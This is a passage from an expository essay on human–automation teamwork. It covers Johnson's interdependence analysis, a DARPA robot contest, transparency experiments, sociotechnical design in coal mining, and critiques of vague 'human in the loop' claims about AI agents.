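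Machines often fail to meet these requirements because they work silently. When ice makes one wing lift less than the other, an autopilot can compensate without the crew knowing. It may continue until it reaches the limit of its authority, leaving the crew to take over late and unprepared. A human pilot who had to push harder and harder on the controls would probably mention it. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues point out that such alarms tend to sound too early or too late.

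They also note that adaptive automation, which adjusts itself to the operator, is harder to predict, so the operator may become less willing to adjust to it.

### Working out who depends on whom

Johnson and colleagues turned these ideas into a procedure. They start from capacity, which is everything someone needs to do a job competently alone, including knowledge, skill and time. A person or machine that lacks some of this capacity is dependent. Interdependence is the set of relationships that people and machines use to manage their dependencies. Some dependencies are hard, as when a robot can lift only 50 pounds and the load is heavier. Others are soft, as when a colleague says "watch your step" and helps someone who could have managed without the warning. Johnson and colleagues suspect that good teams differ from great ones mainly in how they handle soft dependencies.

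Each relationship can create new dependencies. A blind person relies on a guide dog to get about safely, and the dog needs the person to direct it, a need it did not have before they began working together.

To support a relationship, a designer has to provide observability, predictability and directability in both directions. Observability means each party can see what matters about the other's state and knowledge. Predictability means each can rely on the other's actions when planning its own. Directability means each can influence the other, whether by a command or a hint. Johnson and colleagues want only enough of each to support the relationship, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

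The analysis is a table. The designer breaks the task into steps and uses colours to rate how well one party could perform each step and how much the other could help. The designer then swaps the roles and rates each step again. For the performer, green means able to do the step, yellow means not fully reliable, orange means some capacity but not enough, and red means no capacity. For the helper, green means that help would improve efficiency, yellow means that it would improve reliability, orange means that the performer needs it, and red means that the helper can contribute nothing.

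Suppose the A330 in the second experiment had software that could run the checklist for shutting down an overheating engine. Part of the table might look like this, with the software as performer.

| Step | Software's capacity | What the pilots could add | What the design then needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise that the oil is too hot | Yellow: a faulty sensor would mislead it | Yellow: comparing other engine readings | The pilots can see which reading started the checklist (observability) |
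| Shut off the fuel | Green | Yellow: catching a command to the wrong engine | The software names the engine and pauses first (predictability), and the pilots can stop it (directability) |
| Move the electrical load to another generator | Green | Red: the switch is too quick for them to help | Nothing for this relationship |
| Choose where to land | Orange: it can calculate landing distances | Orange: they must weigh weather, damage and passengers | The pilots' choice changes what the software calculates (directability) |

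An engineer who gave each step to whichever party could do it would leave the fuel step to the software. The table shows that the pilots could still make that step safer, and what they would need to do so. The pause also makes the software depend on the pilots to be watching when it names the engine. In the reversed table, the pilots would run the checklist and the software might point out an item they had skipped.

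The colours record what the pilots could do, but other experiments suggest that people often do less. The pilots may be startled after a lightning strike, and they may stop comparing readings after a hundred correct checklists, much as the circuit-board inspectors overlooked defects that the robot had not marked. A designer could therefore rate the pilots yellow for a check that they would seldom make.

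### A robot contest

Johnson's group used the method in a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Twenty-six teams from eight countries remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot, with a communication delay of at least half a second. The robot had to cross rough ground, drive a car, and connect a hose and turn on a valve. The group came first with 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up scored 39.

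The hose task shows what the analysis contributed. The group first tried to automate grasping and lifting by replaying a recording of a successful attempt. This kept failing because the robot could not tell whether it had grasped the hose, and the replay gave the human operator no chance to check. The group then let the operator step through the recording, who could then see a mistake coming but still not correct it. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip any step. Across five runs, the group used about 50 recorded sequences, and half of them needed some intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered each time.

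The group also kept a clumsy way of moving the robot's arm one joint at a time, although the operator used it for only about one arm command in a hundred. Three of the five runs would have failed without it. An engineer removing rarely used functions might well have deleted it.

But the teams in the contest wrote their own software, so the winners' walking program or the operator's skill may have made the difference. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method, but they argue that the method offers a repeatable way to find them. Testing this would require several design teams to build an interface for the same robot, some with the method and some without.

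### Making automation visible

Researchers have tested observability more thoroughly than the rest of the scheme, usually under the name "transparency". A transparent system shows operators what the automation is responsible for, what it can do, what it is trying to achieve and what effect it is having.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator. The first two made component-level automation visible, including controllers and the interlocks that stop equipment from operating in unsafe conditions. The crews benefited, as the principle predicts. In the third, automation took over carrying out procedures and separate displays represented it as an agent, but the benefits did not appear.

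Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn designers not to assume that the principle extends to agent-like automation. The reason is uncertain, because the third experiment differed from the others in both its displays and the kind of automation. Showing why a valve will not open may answer a question the operator already has, whereas a display about an agent may give the operator one more thing to watch.

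*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, more than half of them on military tasks. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people were supervising an agent or responding to its proposals. The results varied with the task and with how designers fitted the extra information into the display. The paper also describes an earlier review that found attempts to validate four transparency models, including Johnson's, largely incomplete or inconclusive.

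### Planning the equipment and the jobs together

A crew with excellent displays might still work badly because of how its employer arranges shifts, pay or supervision. Sociotechnical design deals with this by planning equipment, jobs and organisation together. The approach goes back to a 1951 study of British coal mining by Eric Trist, of the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner.

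Before mechanisation, miners had often worked in small groups that chose their own members and did the whole job. The longwall method introduced conveyors and a much longer coal face. Managers divided about 40 men among three shifts and gave most of them a single task, such as cutting or loading the coal. Each shift depended on the one before and had to cope with any work it left unfinished, but men on different shifts hardly met. Trist and Bamforth described low output, absenteeism, strain and blame between shifts. The small groups had also been better at adapting to uneven seams and bad roofs, which managers could not schedule for.

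Trist and other researchers later studied mines where men used similar longwall equipment but shared the tasks and the pay across shifts. These groups produced more and were absent less, which suggests that the machinery did not make the bad jobs inevitable. However, nobody had assigned the miners to one arrangement or the other, so differences between the groups or coal faces could account for some of the gap.

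When Uber cut its test cars to one operator each, reviewers taking a sociotechnical approach would have asked who would now keep that person alert. Stanton and colleagues describe an earlier field study in which control-room teams with a strict hierarchy spent more of their time reacting to the system than teams with a flatter structure did. Screen designers don't control the hierarchy, so sociotechnical design needs the cooperation of managers, which makes it harder to carry out and test.

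### AI agents and the human "in the loop"

Human factors specialists are now arguing over which of these models should guide the design of AI agents. In *Can't we pretty please retire the phrase functional allocation?* (2026), a message to colleagues, Michael Rayo of Ohio State University complains that most AI developers treat a level of automation as a goal and as a reliable description of performance. Rayo points out that a level gives only an upper limit on what the machine can do, and wants designers to study how people and machines move between ways of sharing the work. The message is an appeal and contains no supporting data.

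Johnson's three needs apply to an agent that writes software. The developer has to see what the agent has changed, know when it will depart from its plan, and be able to correct it midway. The experienced developers who assumed that a coding agent would stick to its plan did so although nobody had established that it was predictable. A useful trial would give two groups of developers the same agent, but give only one group an interface built from an interdependence analysis, and count how many errors planted in the agent's work each group caught.

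Many descriptions of AI systems are much vaguer than this. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that companies, regulators and researchers offer a "human in the loop" as reassurance without explaining what the person does. One definition they quote requires only human input "at some level". The name comes from greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are.

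Wilson and colleagues trace the idea of a person "in the loop" back to Sheridan's drawings of supervisory control, where information flows from sensors to a person and instructions flow back to the machine. A loan decision has no such loop, because the outcome does not normally return to the sources of the information. In everyday use, "in the loop" can also mean being kept informed, which does not imply that the person can change anything. Organisations can benefit from this vagueness, because some rights under the EU's data protection regulation apply only when a decision rests "solely on automated processing", and an organisation can avoid them by involving a person, however slightly.

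The paper supports the charge of vagueness, but does not measure how often the people in these systems have no real influence. It proposes surveys and workplace observation to find out. It also cites an analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people and AI systems together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses mainly in decision tasks. Its questions for any such system are who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. A designer who had filled in Johnson's table could answer most of these.

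### Objections to the joint models

Calling a machine a teammate may mislead the people who work with it. Klein and colleagues wrote that no machine existing or foreseeable at the time could fully enter into the agreement that human teams rely on, and compared a possible future machine teammate to a young child or a novice. They also noted that people guess what a colleague is thinking by imagining their own thoughts in the same position, which works badly with machines. Bradshaw and colleagues add that only people can be held responsible for what happens. An operator who treats the software as a colleague may relax as they would with a reliable human partner, although the software faces no consequences if it fails. Designers can avoid much of this risk by adopting the requirements without calling the machine a "teammate".

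The models also guide designers more than they predict results. Johnson and colleagues write that their analysis identifies the available options but does not determine which to choose, and that choosing a mechanism will probably remain more of an art than a science. De Winter and Dodou's complaint about theories of partnership is therefore still partly justified. But the interdependence table is more specific than advice to make people and machines get along, and researchers could test claims drawn from it in a simulator. In the checklist example, they could have the software name the wrong engine, with and without the pause, and count how many crews stop the software.

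A joint system of people and machines may itself be too narrow a unit of analysis. *Design of joint systems* criticises Hollnagel and Woods's approach for focusing on the relationship between people and technology and leaving out the activity and surroundings in which they work. Fass objects that the approach also leaves out the body, and this objection still applies because the later definition of a cognitive system fits a suitable machine as well as a living thing.

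The joint models can accommodate the body, but nothing in them prompts a designer to consider it. Bodily states can show up in the control modes, since Stanton and colleagues describe scrambled behaviour as impulsive or even panicky, and haptic shared control gives the operator observability and directability through the hands. However, an analyst could classify the last minutes of Air France 447 as scrambled control, and the label would fit equally well whether the cause was shock, lack of practice or a misleading stall warning. An airline deciding whether to change its training or its cockpit displays would need to know which it was.
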